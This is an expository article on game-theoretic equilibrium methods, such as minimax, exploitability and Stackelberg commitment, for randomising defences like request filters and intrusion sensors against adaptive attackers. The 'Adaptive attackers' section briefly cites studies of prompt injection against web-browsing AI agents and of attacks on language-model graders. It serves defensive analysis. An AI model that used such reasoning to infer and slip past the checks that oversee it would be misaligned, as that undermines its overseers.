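# Approximate equilibrium methods for imperfect-information games, and their use in choosing defences against adaptive attackers

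## The problem and the game theory it needs

Approximate equilibrium methods are algorithms for computing near-optimal strategies in games where each player sees only part of the situation. Poker is the standard test case, since a player must bet without seeing the opponent's cards. The same mathematics applies to defending a system against an attacker. The defender often has several safeguards but cannot run them all at once, and an attacker who works out which one is in use can pick an attack that gets past it. Choosing a safeguard at random removes that advantage, and game theory provides a way to calculate the probability of using each one.

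A game is any situation in which each player's result depends on the other players' choices as well as their own. In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain always equals the other's loss. In a general-sum game, the players' payoffs need not be opposed. Much of the theory below assumes a zero-sum game, but real attackers may not fit that assumption because they can want something other than to harm the defender.

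### Two filters and two attacks

Suppose a defender can run one of two filters on an incoming request, and an attacker picks one of two types of attack. Neither sees the other's choice in advance. The table gives each combination's attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| | Filter 1 | Filter 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack 1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
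| Attack 2 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

If the defender always runs filter 1, an attacker who has worked this out will use attack 2, with a success rate of 0.7. If the defender always runs filter 2, the attacker will use attack 1, with a success rate of 0.6. Filter 2 is therefore the best fixed choice.

Now let the defender run filter 1 with probability p and filter 2 otherwise. The two attacks then succeed at these rates:

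- Attack 1: 0.1p + 0.6(1 − p) = 0.6 − 0.5p
- Attack 2: 0.7p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.5p

As p increases, the first rate falls and the second rises. The attacker will choose the attack with the higher success rate, so the defender does best where the two rates are equal, at p = 0.4. Both attacks then succeed with probability 0.4. This cuts the attacker's worst-case success rate from 0.6 to 0.4 without improving either filter.

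The attacker can do a similar calculation. If the attacker uses attack 1 with probability q, the success rate is 0.7 − 0.6q against filter 1 and 0.2 + 0.4q against filter 2. These are equal at q = 0.5, where both come to 0.4. An attacker who mixes half and half therefore gets 0.4 whichever filter is running, and no defence built from these two filters can push the figure lower. A single formula, which comes from multiplying out the four cases, contains both results:

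success rate = 0.4 − (p − 0.4)(q − 0.5)

At p = 0.4 the product vanishes and the attacker's choice stops mattering. At q = 0.5 the defender's choice stops mattering.

A 1994 experiment by Michael Littman shows how a predictable player can be exploited in a larger game. He trained two programs on a simplified simulated soccer game. One learned a fixed policy by ordinary reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards), and the other learned to randomise to guard against the worst case. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) reports that when each program faced a challenger that set out to beat it, the fixed policy won no games and the randomised policy won 37.5 per cent.

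### The minimax theorem

Both calculations in the two-filter example arrive at 0.4, and a general theorem guarantees that they must. Write u(x, y) for the attacker's expected success rate when the defender uses mix x and the attacker uses mix y. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many choices,

min over x of [max over y of u(x, y)] = max over y of [min over x of u(x, y)] = v

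On the left, the defender settles on a mix first and the attacker replies to it. On the right, the order is reversed. The common number v is the value of the game. A mix that secures it for the defender is a maximin strategy, the strategy with the best guaranteed payoff whatever the opponent does. (The defender's payoff here is minus u, so maximising the guarantee means minimising the attacker's best success rate.)

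The equality depends on both players choosing at random. With fixed choices, the defender can hold the attacker to 0.6, while the attacker can guarantee only 0.2, which is what attack 2 yields against filter 2. Randomising with the right probabilities lowers the first number and raises the second until they are equal.

The defender therefore loses nothing by announcing the probabilities. An attacker who knows that filter 1 runs 40 per cent of the time still succeeds at a rate of 0.4. But an attacker who could see which filter was running before choosing an attack would use attack 2 against filter 1 and attack 1 against filter 2, and would succeed at a rate of 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64. That is worse for the defender than running filter 2 every time, so a randomised defence can be worse than a fixed one if attackers can see each draw.

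### Best response, approximate equilibrium and exploitability

A best response is a strategy that does as well as possible against a given opponent strategy. Against a known mix x, the attacker's best response is any y that maximises u(x, y). At least one best response is always a single attack, because the success rate of a mixture is an average of the separate attacks' rates and cannot exceed the highest. Checking each attack in turn is therefore enough to find the worst case for a filter mix. In larger games, finding a best response to a fixed opponent is likewise a problem with only one decision-maker. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, use this fact to train attackers by reinforcement learning against a frozen opponent.

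Two strategies that are best responses to each other form a Nash equilibrium. In the two-filter example the only such pair is p = 0.4 with q = 0.5. Algorithms for large games usually stop short of an exact solution and return an approximate equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain more than a small amount, epsilon, by changing alone. For a pair (x, y) the two conditions are:

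- Attacker: max over y′ of u(x, y′) − u(x, y) ≤ ε
- Defender: u(x, y) − min over x′ of u(x′, y) ≤ ε

If a defender runs each filter half the time and an attacker uses attack 1 with probability 0.6, the success rate is 0.39. The attacker could raise it to 0.45 by switching entirely to attack 2, a gain of 0.06. The defender could lower it to 0.34 by switching entirely to filter 1, a gain of 0.05. This pair of strategies is therefore an approximate equilibrium with epsilon equal to 0.06, the larger of the two gains.

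A defender cares less about the pair than about the defence alone, since the real attacker has no obligation to play the other half. Exploitability measures this. It is how much more than the game's value a best-responding opponent can take from a strategy:

exploitability of x = max over y of u(x, y) − v

Against the 50-50 filter mix, attack 1 succeeds at a rate of 0.35 and attack 2 at 0.45. The game's value is 0.4, so the mix's exploitability is 0.45 − 0.4 = 0.05. If the defender runs filter 1 with probability p, the exploitability is half the distance between p and 0.4, which gives 0.2 for always running filter 2 and 0.3 for always running filter 1. A moderate error in the probabilities therefore raises exploitability much less here than not randomising at all.

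Adding the two gains in the definition of an approximate equilibrium cancels the current success rate u(x, y) and leaves the exploitability of the defender's strategy plus that of the attacker's. When a solver returns an approximate equilibrium of a zero-sum game, the defender's strategy therefore has an exploitability of at most two epsilon.

Researchers use "exploitability" for different quantities, so published figures need to be compared with care. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (Milec, Kovařík and Lisý, 2025) uses the definition above, for one strategy. *No-Regret Strategy Solving in Imperfect-Information Games via Pre-Trained Embedding* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds the figures for both players. Timbers and colleagues call that sum NashConv and use "exploitability" for the average over the players, as does *OpenSpiel* (2019), a software library for research on games. For the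 pair of strategies just described, the three conventions give 0.05, 0.11 and 0.055.

Results against particular opponents are a poor substitute for any of these measures. Timbers and colleagues trained an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent on Leduc poker, a small version of the game, and matched it against a near-equilibrium player. The agent lost by an average of 0.72 per game. Best responses to the same agent would have won 4.78 across the two seats, or about 2.4 per seat. The near-equilibrium player won much less because its strategy was designed to limit its own losses rather than to exploit the agent's weaknesses.

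The same restraint is a disadvantage for a defender who plays the maximin strategy. If the attacker in the two-filter example sends attack 2 every time, the 0.4 mix still concedes 0.4, while filter 2 alone would concede 0.2. But filter 2 alone has an exploitability of 0.2, which the attacker could use if it noticed the change. Milec and colleagues treat this trade-off as a separate problem, in which a player tries to profit from an opponent's known mistakes while limiting the possible loss to a fully rational opponent.

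### Game trees and information sets

Each side in the two-filter game makes one choice. Real defences involve sequences, such as a check, a reply, and a second check that depends on the first. Game theorists describe these with a game tree, or extensive-form game. Each point in the tree is a history of everything that has happened so far, and each branch is a possible next action. At every point before the end, either a player chooses the action or chance determines it with fixed probabilities. Every ending gives each player a payoff.

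Information sets represent hidden information in the game tree. Each one is a group of positions that the player to move cannot tell apart, so the player must behave the same way at all of them.

*Foundations of extensive-form games* (Farina, 2024) illustrates this with Kuhn poker, a three-card game. Two players each receive one card from a jack, a queen and a king, so there are six equally likely deals. Each player puts in one dollar, and either may bet one more in a single betting round. A first player who holds the queen can't tell whether the opponent holds the jack or the king, so those two positions in the tree belong to one information set. The game has twelve information sets, six for each player.

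The two-filter example fits the same format. The defender moves first and picks a filter, which leads to two positions where the attacker moves. Both positions are in one information set because the attacker cannot see which filter was picked. If the attacker learns which filter is in use, that set splits in two and the attacker can choose a separate attack for each filter, which produced the success rate of 0.64.

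A player has perfect recall if it never forgets what it saw or did. Formally, all positions in an information set must share the same record of that player's earlier information sets and actions, since a player who remembered a difference could use it to tell the positions apart. A player has imperfect recall if this condition fails. Perfect recall differs from perfect information, where every information set contains a single position, as in chess. A poker player who remembers everything has perfect recall but not perfect information, because the opponent's cards are hidden.

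### Mixed strategies, behaviour strategies and Kuhn's theorem

A player can randomise in two ways in a game with several moves. With a mixed strategy, the player draws a complete plan from a probability distribution before play, and the plan specifies what to do at every information set. With a behaviour strategy, the player makes a separate random choice at each information set. The two are equivalent in the two-filter example, where each side decides only once.

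The difference between mixed and behaviour strategies appears once there are two decisions. Suppose a request passes through two checkpoints, and the defender runs filter 1 or filter 2 at each. One mixed strategy is to toss a single coin beforehand to decide which filter to run at both checkpoints. A defender who remembers the first choice can reproduce this with a behaviour strategy, by choosing evenly at the first checkpoint and repeating that filter at the second.

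A defender who has forgotten the first choice cannot play "1 then 1" half the time and "2 then 2" the other half by randomising at each checkpoint. If the defender runs filter 1 with probability a at the first checkpoint and, independently, b at the second, then "1 then 1" has probability ab, which must be one half, and "1 then 2" has probability a(1 − b), which must be zero. So b = 1 and a = 0.5, but then "2 then 1" occurs half the time when it should never occur. Giacomo Bonanno's *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) uses a one-player game with this structure to show what goes wrong without perfect recall.

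Kuhn's theorem, which the textbook dates to 1953, rules the problem out for players with perfect recall. For such a player, every mixed strategy has a behaviour strategy that produces the same probabilities over the endings of the game, whatever the other players do, and every behaviour strategy has an equivalent mixed strategy. Conditioning converts a mixed strategy into a behaviour strategy. The probability of an action at an information set is the total weight of the plans that allow play to reach that set and choose the action there, divided by the total weight of all plans that allow play to reach the set. If the defender puts weight 0.2 on "1 then 1", 0.2 on "1 then 2" and 0.6 on "2 then 2", the behaviour strategy runs filter 1 at the first checkpoint with probability 0.4. After filter 1 it chooses between the two filters with equal probability, and after filter 2 it always runs filter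 2 again.

Thompson (1952), in the RAND Corporation working paper *Behavior Strategies in Finite Games*, proved that perfect recall is also necessary for this translation to work in general. He argued that behaviour strategies are worth studying even where the translation fails, because a "player" may be a team whose members cannot agree on a common plan beforehand or communicate during play. Servers that filter requests without sharing a record of their choices are in much the same position.

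Kuhn's theorem makes large games manageable. In Kuhn poker, each player has six information sets with two actions at each, so there are 2⁶ = 64 complete plans per player, but a behaviour strategy needs only six probabilities. Each additional two-way decision doubles the number of plans but adds only one probability. Timbers and colleagues count roughly 10¹⁴ decision points in two-player limit Texas hold'em, so listing its complete plans is infeasible.

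The minimax theorem also holds in behaviour strategies for two-player zero-sum games with perfect recall, as Fu, Yin and colleagues (2025) set out in *Beyond Outcome-Based Imperfect-Recall*, but it can fail when a player forgets. *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness* (2025) extends Kuhn's step from mixed to behaviour strategies to players who have perfect recall but do not know of every move available in the game, a case that matters to defenders.

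### Adaptive attackers

An adaptive attacker knows the defence's design, or learns from earlier attempts, and changes the attack accordingly. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), a study of AI systems that browse the web, the non-adaptive attacker does not know the defence and uses a fixed default attack, while the adaptive attacker knows the defence's inputs, prompts and decision rules, but not the internal parameters of its underlying model. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025), which tests language models used as graders, separates an attacker who knows the filtering rules from one who adjusts later messages in response to the system's replies. Equilibrium analysis already allows for an attacker who knows the rules. In the two-filter example, that attacker can know the whole table and the 0.4 probability, but not the next draw, and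 will still succeed 40 per cent of the time. Analysing an attacker who learns over repeated attempts requires a larger model of the game, because each reply can reveal something about the defence, and even a low success rate per attempt can eventually lead to a breach.

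## Writing a defence down as a game

The two-filter example began with a finished table. For a real system, the defender has to build that table, and mistakes at this stage affect every later calculation. The defender usually lists, in order, the players, the actions open to each of them, what each one sees and when, the possible outcomes, and what each outcome is worth to each player. *Game Theory Meets LLM and Agentic AI* (Zhu, 2025) gives much the same list for computer security, and counts ordinary users among the players because their mistakes can create openings for an attacker. If users aren't trying to outguess anyone, a modeller can treat their actions as chance events with fixed probabilities.

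In *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) follow these steps for a defender who places sensors along a network's links while an attacker picks routes to valuable targets. The defender's action is a complete configuration, which specifies the sensor on each link, if any, and where its data is processed. A configuration is feasible if it stays within a budget, a server's capacity and a limit on false alarms across all its sensors. If each of ten sensors independently has a 0.0055 probability of a false alarm, the highest figure in the paper's experiments, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9945¹⁰, or about 5.4 per cent.

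The defender randomises over complete configurations, so every draw is feasible. Tossing a separate coin for each link would not guarantee this. If a defender has only one sensor and tosses a fair coin for each of two links, both links will be assigned a sensor a quarter of the time.

The attacker can choose one route to each of several targets, or stay away. Including the option to stay away lets the game account for deterrence, where the defence makes an attack not worth trying.

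If the two links on a route have detection probabilities of 0.30 and 0.58, and detections are independent, the attacker gets through undetected with probability 0.7 × 0.42 = 0.294. Each target has four payoffs, one for each player if the defender detects the attack and one for each if not. The defender's expected payoff for this route is 0.294 times its payoff for a missed attack plus 0.706 times its payoff for a detected one.

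### Partially observable stochastic games

One small table is enough for a single exchange. When an attack unfolds over time and each side sees only part of it, the standard description is a partially observable stochastic game (POSG). Bernstein, Hansen and colleagues (2004), in *Dynamic Programming for Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, define it by these parts:

- a set of players
- a set of states S, with a probability distribution b₀ over the starting state
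- a set of actions Aᵢ for each player i
- a set of observations Oᵢ for each player i
- transition and observation probabilities P(s′, o | s, a), the chance that the players' joint action a in state s leads to state s′ and produces the observations o
- a reward Rᵢ(s, a) for each player i
- a horizon, which is the number of stages

At each stage the players act simultaneously, and each then receives a reward and an observation. Each player tries to maximise its total reward. A player can base its choice only on its own past actions and observations, so each such history serves as an information set.

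*Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Responses Against Dynamic Attackers* (Hammar and Stadler, 2023) specifies every part of the game for an organisation that has to decide when to respond to a suspected break-in.

| Part of the game | Intrusion response |
|---|---|
| Players | Defender and attacker |
| States | No intrusion, intrusion under way, game over |
| Starting state | No intrusion |
| Defender's actions | Wait, or take the next defensive measure in a fixed order |
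| Attacker's actions | Wait, or act: the first act starts the intrusion and the second ends it |
| Observations | The defender sees a weighted count of security alerts; the attacker sees the alerts, the state and the defender's past actions |
| Transitions | The attacker starts the intrusion; at each later step it fails with a probability that rises with each measure |
| Rewards | The defender loses for each step it waits during an intrusion and for each false response, and gains for a response during an intrusion; the attacker gets the opposite |
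| Horizon | No fixed length: play ends when the intrusion fails, the attacker withdraws or the defender uses its last measure |

Both players also know how many measures remain. The experiments use seven, from revoking user certificates to blocking the gateway. Blocking the gateway stops any intrusion but also cuts off legitimate clients. Hammar and Stadler divide the penalty for a false response by the number of measures remaining, so the penalty for falsely using the seventh is seven times that for the first.

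The defender can't see the state directly, so it has to estimate the probability that an intrusion is under way. Suppose the estimate is 0.1, and the defender then sees a burst of alerts that occurs in 60 per cent of steps during an intrusion and 10 per cent of steps otherwise (the figures are invented). By Bayes' rule, the new estimate is (0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.4. The full calculation also allows for the chance that the attacker has just started or stopped, so it depends on an assumption about the attacker's strategy. Hammar and Stadler prove that if higher alert counts point more strongly to an intrusion, the defender has a best response in which it takes the next measure whenever the estimate reaches a threshold. This threshold never falls as the defender uses up its measures.

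Their attacker knows everything except the defender's current move. *Learning Security Strategies through Game Play and Optimal Stopping* (2022) uses the same assumption to cover attackers with inside information about the monitoring. This is cautious because an attacker can always ignore extra information. *Partially-Observable Security Games for Automating Attack-Defense Analysis* (2022) points out that a defence that wins against a fully informed attacker also wins against a partly informed one. However, the defender may accept more disruption than a less informed attacker would justify. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) instead gives the two players separate states and makes the observations public.

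A single table can in principle represent any POSG with a fixed horizon, with one row or column for each complete plan, but Bernstein and colleagues point out that the number of plans grows doubly exponentially with the horizon. With two actions and two possible observations per stage, a player has 32,768 complete plans over four stages and more than two billion over five.

One-shot games also fit the POSG format. *HSVI Can Solve Zero-Sum Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Delage, Dibangoye and colleagues, 2022) shows this with matching pennies, in which two players each secretly choose a side of a coin and one of them wins if the sides match. The state stores the first player's choice, and the second player receives a blank observation before choosing. In the two-filter example, the state likewise records the filter, the attacker receives a blank observation, and the horizon is two.

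### Who sees what before acting

Timing determines whether randomising is worthwhile. The table gives the attacker's success rate in the two-filter example when both sides play as well as they can. The last row assumes the defender has a detector that identifies the attack type correctly 80 per cent of the time.

| What the players see | Defender does not randomise | Defender may randomise |
|---|---|---|
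| The attacker knows the probabilities but not the draw | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| The attacker sees the draw before acting | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| The defender sees the attack before choosing a filter | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| The defender sees the attack through the imperfect detector | 0.3 | 0.28 |

Write xᵢ for the probability of filter i and u(i, j) for the success rate of attack j against it. One inequality explains the difference between a hidden draw and a visible one:

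max over j of [Σᵢ xᵢ u(i, j)] ≤ Σᵢ xᵢ [max over j of u(i, j)]

On the left, the attacker must use one attack against whichever filter comes up, while on the right, the attacker picks the best attack for each filter. Randomising behind a hidden draw helps in the two-filter example because the filters have different weaknesses. If the same attack were the most successful against both, the two sides would be equal and randomising would gain nothing.

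When the attacker sees the draw, the right-hand side applies. In the example it equals 0.7p + 0.6(1 − p), where p is the probability of filter 1. This is an average of the two filters' worst cases, so it can't be lower than the smaller of them, 0.6, which the defender can achieve by running filter 2 every time. Lin and colleagues make the same argument for games in which the players' payoffs need not be opposed.

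When the defender sees the attack first, it can run filter 1 against attack 1 and filter 2 against attack 2. The attacks then succeed at rates of 0.1 and 0.2, so the attacker will choose attack 2. The defender has no reason to randomise, because a single filter is always a best response to a known attack. Hammar and Stadler prove a related result for their game, that if the defender can always tell whether an intrusion is under way, there is an equilibrium in which neither player randomises.

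That conclusion depends on the defender seeing everything relevant. If the defender always trusts the 80 per cent detector, attack 1 succeeds at a rate of 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.2 and attack 2 at 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.3. The defender can do slightly better by running filter 1 only 80 per cent of the time when the detector indicates attack 1, and filter 2 in all other cases, so that both attacks succeed at a rate of 0.28. Randomising is useful again because the attacker can exploit the detector's mistakes, though the gain is much smaller than with no detector.

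### Hidden and visible sensors

Lin and colleagues compare three cases on the same network: the players choose simultaneously, the attacker sees the configuration, and the attacker knows only the probability of each configuration. When the defender commits first and the attacker responds, the outcome is a Stackelberg equilibrium.

The smallest example has two separate routes to two targets and one perfect sensor. An undetected attack gives the defender −1 and the attacker 3, while a detected attack gives the defender 1 and the attacker −1. If the attacker can see the sensor, it takes the other route, and the defender gets −1. If the defender instead places the sensor by a hidden coin toss, an attack on either route is worth (3 − 1)/2 = 1 to the attacker on average, so it attacks both targets. The defender catches one attack and misses the other, for a total of 0, which is better than −1 even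 though there are more attacks.

Hiding the draw also makes the attacker's problem harder to solve. When the configuration is visible, finding the route most likely to avoid detection is a shortest-path problem, which computers solve quickly. Lin and colleagues prove that finding the attacker's best response to a hidden mix is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm is fast on every large case. The problem is hard because all the sensors come from the same draw. Suppose a route passes through two stages, each with branches A and B. The defender watches both A branches half the time and both B branches the other half. A route that stays on A or stays on B gets through half the time, while a route that switches never does. Each branch is open half the time, so multiplying the averages would wrongly give every route a one-in-four chance.

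The paper's experiments run algorithms on generated networks of up to ten nodes. They measure how well the algorithms solve the model, but do not test whether its payoffs match a real network.

### Estimating payoffs from tests

A defender fills in a table of success rates by running each attack against each filter many times and recording the share that succeed. A game with several stages also needs estimates of the transition and observation probabilities. Hammar and Stadler built a working replica of a network with 31 devices and ran attacks and responses on it alongside simulated client traffic. They used the logs to estimate how often each alert level occurs with and without an intrusion. They then computed strategies in a faster simulation based on those estimates and evaluated the strategies on the replica.

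A defender can use Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on sampling error, to work out how many tests a table needs. If the defender runs n independent tests, the measured rate is off by d or more with probability at most 2exp(−2nd²). In the two-filter table, 1,016 tests per entry are enough for all four entries to be within 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence, because 8exp(−2n × 0.05²) is then at most 0.05. A table with 400 entries needs 1,937 tests per entry, which raises the total from about 4,000 to about 775,000.

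If testers stop improving an attack too early, its measured success rate will be too low, however often they run it. The defender has to allow for that shortfall in d as well as for sampling error.

### How payoff errors affect the defence

A defender who solves an estimated table can bound the damage from errors in it. If every estimated success rate is within d of the true rate, then the expected success rate for any pair of mixes is also within d of its true value, because it is a weighted average of the table's entries.

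Write W(x) for the true success rate of the attacker's best response to mix x, and Ŵ(x) for the same quantity in the estimated table. Each attack's success rate against x differs between the tables by at most d, so the highest rates do too:

|W(x) − Ŵ(x)| ≤ d for every x

The true value v is the minimum of W, and the estimated value v̂ is the minimum of Ŵ. Two functions that never differ by more than d have minimums that differ by at most d, so |v − v̂| ≤ d.

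Now let x̂ be the best mix for the estimated table and x* the best mix for the true one. Then

W(x̂) ≤ Ŵ(x̂) + d ≤ Ŵ(x*) + d ≤ W(x*) + 2d = v + 2d

The first and last steps switch between the two tables, and each adds d to the bound. The middle step holds because x̂ is optimal in the estimated table. The computed mix therefore has an exploitability of at most 2d, or 2d + ε if the solver stops within ε of the estimated optimum.

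Suppose the figures in the two-filter example are estimates with errors of at most d = 0.05. The estimated value is 0.4, so the true value lies between 0.35 and 0.45. The 40-60 mix concedes at most 0.45, which is within 0.1 of the best achievable rate. Always running filter 2 concedes at least 0.55, so the defender can be sure that randomising is better. With d = 0.1, both could concede 0.5.

The actual loss in this example cannot reach 0.1. In one of the worst cases, both rates for attack 1 are 0.05 higher than measured and both rates for attack 2 are 0.05 lower. The attacker's best success rate is then 0.45 against the 40-60 mix, but would be 0.4 against an even split. In other games the loss can reach the full 2d. For example, if there is only one attack and tests put its success rate at 0.5 against each of two filters, the defender may pick a filter with a true rate of 0.55 when the other's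 is 0.45.

The same proof works for a game with several stages if d bounds the error in expected payoff for every pair of complete plans. Small errors at each stage can accumulate, so the defender needs to check the estimates over whole runs.

### Common modelling errors

The bound does not protect a defender against an attack left out of the table. Suppose a third attack succeeds half the time against either filter. Testers who look for the best attack against each filter separately will find attack 2 for filter 1 and attack 1 for filter 2, and may never list the third. But against the 40-60 mix, the third attack succeeds at a rate of 0.5, while the other two succeed at a rate of only 0.4. Lin and colleagues found a similar problem in their networks. When they considered only the best routes against each configuration in the mix, they found the attacker's true best response in 53.8 per cent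 of 3,000 comparisons. Adding routes from a search based on the whole mix raised this to 99.2 per cent in their best setting.

A model can also restrict attackers too much. In Hammar and Stadler's model, the attacker chooses when to start and stop but follows a predefined strategy in between. Their analysis therefore gives no guarantee against an attacker who changes methods partway through.

Another mistake is to assume the draw is secret when attackers can infer it, for example from differences in how the system responds. If they do, the 40-60 mix concedes 0.64 instead of the calculated 0.4. Drawing once and keeping the same filter for many requests carries a similar risk, because early attempts can reveal which filter later ones will face.

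Leaving out benign users produces absurd recommendations. If the defender adds a third filter that rejects every request, both attacks fail, and a solver that counts only attack success will choose that filter every time. Lin and colleagues prevent this by limiting false alarms, while Hammar and Stadler penalise the defender for each false response. Setting a penalty requires deciding how bad a blocked user is compared with a successful attack. A limit avoids that decision, but it doesn't reward the defender for keeping false alarms well below the limit. Because Hammar and Stadler's game is zero-sum, their penalty also counts as a gain for the attacker, although a real attacker may not care whether the defender responds to false alarms.

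## Testing whether attacker and defender have opposite interests

Attackers and defenders each have costs and concerns that the other side doesn't share. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014) note in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* that the cost of mounting an attack and its propaganda value can matter to the attacker without much affecting the defender. Both sides can also gain at once, as when an attacker abandons a heavily defended, sensitive target for an undefended one that the defender values little. Some of these departures from the zero-sum assumption don't change the best defence, but others make a zero-sum solution a poor guide to it.

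L(i, j) is the defender's loss and G(i, j) is the attacker's gain when the defender uses filter i and the attacker uses attack j. In the original two-filter example, both equal the attack's success rate.

### Strictly competitive games

A two-player game is strictly competitive if every change of mixes either leaves both expected payoffs unchanged or raises one and lowers the other. Adler, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou (2009) proved in *A Note on Strictly Competitive Games* that this happens only when L is a positive multiple of G plus a constant. The two sides can therefore measure their stakes in different units, but they must agree on the relative sizes of the differences between outcomes.

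One of their proofs also provides a test. If each table is rescaled so that its smallest entry is 0 and its largest is 1, the game is strictly competitive exactly when the two rescaled tables are identical (if either table is constant, both must be). Suppose the game is strictly competitive but the rescaled tables differ. Strict competition forces both tables to have their 0s in the same cells and their 1s in the same cells. By mixing between a 0 cell and a 1 cell, the players can produce any value in between, including the attacker's payoff at the cell where the two tables differ most. The defender must then also be indifferent between that cell and the mix, so the average difference across the mix must equal the largest difference. But the mix puts some weight on the 1 cell, where the difference is zero, so the average must be smaller, which is a contradiction.

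The test has to cover randomised strategies as well as individual cells. Khan, Pedersen and Schrittesser (2024), in *Two-Person Adversarial Games are Zero-Sum*, point out that two players can rank the cells in opposite orders but both prefer the same outcome once they randomise. For example, if the defender loses 1.0 instead of 0.7 when attack 2 meets filter 1, and the rest of the two-filter example stays the same, the rankings are still opposite. But if the defender runs filter 1 and the attacker uses attack 2 four times in five, the attacker gains 0.58 and the defender loses 0.82. If they switch to filter 2 and attack 1, the attacker gains 0.6 and the defender loses 0.6, so both are better off.

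### Costs that depend on one player's action

Many defences fail this strict test for a harmless reason. Suppose filter 1 costs the defender 0.1 to run, in the same units as a successful attack, and the attacker doesn't care about this cost. The attacker's gains haven't changed, so the two attacks still do equally well when filter 1 runs with probability 0.4. The defender is indifferent between the filters when

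0.7 − 0.6q + 0.1 = 0.2 + 0.4q

where q is the probability of attack 1. This gives q = 0.6, up from 0.5, and a loss of 0.44 under either filter. Attacks still succeed 40 per cent of the time, and the remaining 0.04 is the expected cost of running filter 1. The defender's extra cost therefore changes the attacker's mix and leaves the defender's alone.

A zero-sum game gives the same answer. If the attacker received a bonus of 0.1 whenever filter 1 runs, the two tables would be equal again. The bonus can't influence the attacker, because its choice of attack doesn't affect whether it gets the bonus. In general, adding a term to one player's payoff that depends only on the other player's action never changes a best response.

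Moulin and Vial (1978), in *Strategically zero-sum games*, studied the wider class of games that this idea produces. As Korzhyk and colleagues state their criterion, a game is strategically zero-sum if positive weights a and b exist such that

a × (defender's payoff) + b × (attacker's payoff) = (term for the defender's action) + (term for the attacker's action)

The game becomes zero-sum, with the same Nash equilibria, after scaling each player's payoffs and moving each term that depends on only one player's action into the other player's payoff, where it can't affect that player's choice. Moulin and Vial show that the games that can be converted this way are exactly those in which correlation can't improve on any equilibrium that uses every action. Players could correlate their actions, for instance, by having a mediator draw a pair of actions and privately recommend one to each player.

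A defender can check the criterion without searching for the weights. For any two filters and two attacks, calculate

L(1, 1) − L(1, 2) − L(2, 1) + L(2, 2)

and the same quantity for G. Any term that depends on only one player's action cancels out. The game is strategically zero-sum if the first number is the same positive multiple of the second for every choice of two filters and two attacks. The filter-cost example gives −1 for both.

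Korzhyk and colleagues give a small game that fails this test. A defender can guard one of three targets, and an attacker chooses one to attack. The attacker gets 1 if that target is unguarded and 0 if it is guarded. The defender gets 0 if it is unguarded, and 1, 2 or 3 for catching the attacker at the first, second or third target. Comparing the targets two at a time gives −3, −4 and −5 for the defender's losses and −2 each time for the attacker's gains. No single multiple of the attacker's figures matches the defender's, so no rearrangement of one-sided terms can make this game zero-sum.

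### Attack costs and the value of commitment

Costs that only the attacker bears have a further effect when the defender commits first. In a strong Stackelberg equilibrium, the attacker sees the probability of each defence, but not which one is drawn, and picks a best response. If several attacks are equally good for the attacker, it chooses the one that hurts the defender least. The defender chooses the probabilities that minimise its loss, given how the attacker will respond.

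Suppose attack 1 costs the attacker 0.2 and attack 2 is free. If filter 1 runs with probability p, the attacker's net gains are:

- Attack 1: 0.6 − 0.5p − 0.2 = 0.4 − 0.5p
- Attack 2: 0.2 + 0.5p

These are equal at p = 0.2. The defender's losses are still the success rates, so in the Nash equilibrium the attacker uses each attack half the time and the defender loses 0.4. Lowering the attacker's payoff for attack 1 changes the defender's mix but not its loss.

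If the defender commits to p = 0.2, both attacks are worth 0.3 to the attacker, but attack 1 succeeds half the time and attack 2 only 30 per cent. The attacker breaks the tie in the defender's favour by choosing attack 2, and the defender loses 0.3. A defender who doesn't trust the attacker to do this can raise p very slightly, which makes attack 2 strictly better for the attacker and barely increases the defender's loss.

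The filter probability is 0.2 both with and without commitment, but commitment reduces the loss from 0.4 to 0.3 because the attacker responds differently. Lin and colleagues show that in their network game, when the ratio of the players' stakes is the same at every target, the gain from commitment can't exceed the range of the term that depends only on the attacker's action. The same argument applies here, where that term ranges from 0 to 0.2 and the gain is 0.1. If only the defender has a penalty, the term for the attacker's action is constant and the defender gains nothing by committing.

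A commitment works only if the defender keeps to it. Once the attacker has chosen attack 2, the defender could reduce its loss to 0.2 by running filter 2 every time. But an attacker who expects this would switch to attack 1, which would succeed at a rate of 0.6 and be worth 0.4 to the attacker after its cost.

### Deterrence

If attacking lowers the attacker's payoff enough, the defender's best commitment can prevent attacks altogether. Suppose any attempt lowers the attacker's payoff by 0.45, and the attacker can stay out, which gives both sides zero. Attack 1 is worth trying only if 0.6 − 0.5p exceeds 0.45, so it is unprofitable when p is above 0.3. Attack 2 is unprofitable when p is below 0.5. Every mix with p strictly between 0.3 and 0.5 therefore deters both attacks.

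Neither filter can do this alone, because the attacker would succeed at a rate of 0.6 or 0.7, depending on the filter. For any attack cost between 0.4 and 0.6, the defender can deter attacks only by randomising. Below 0.4, no mix of these filters deters them.

This works only if the attacker knows about the mix. An attacker who wrongly believes that filter 2 always runs will expect attack 1 to be worth 0.6 − 0.45 = 0.15, and will attack.

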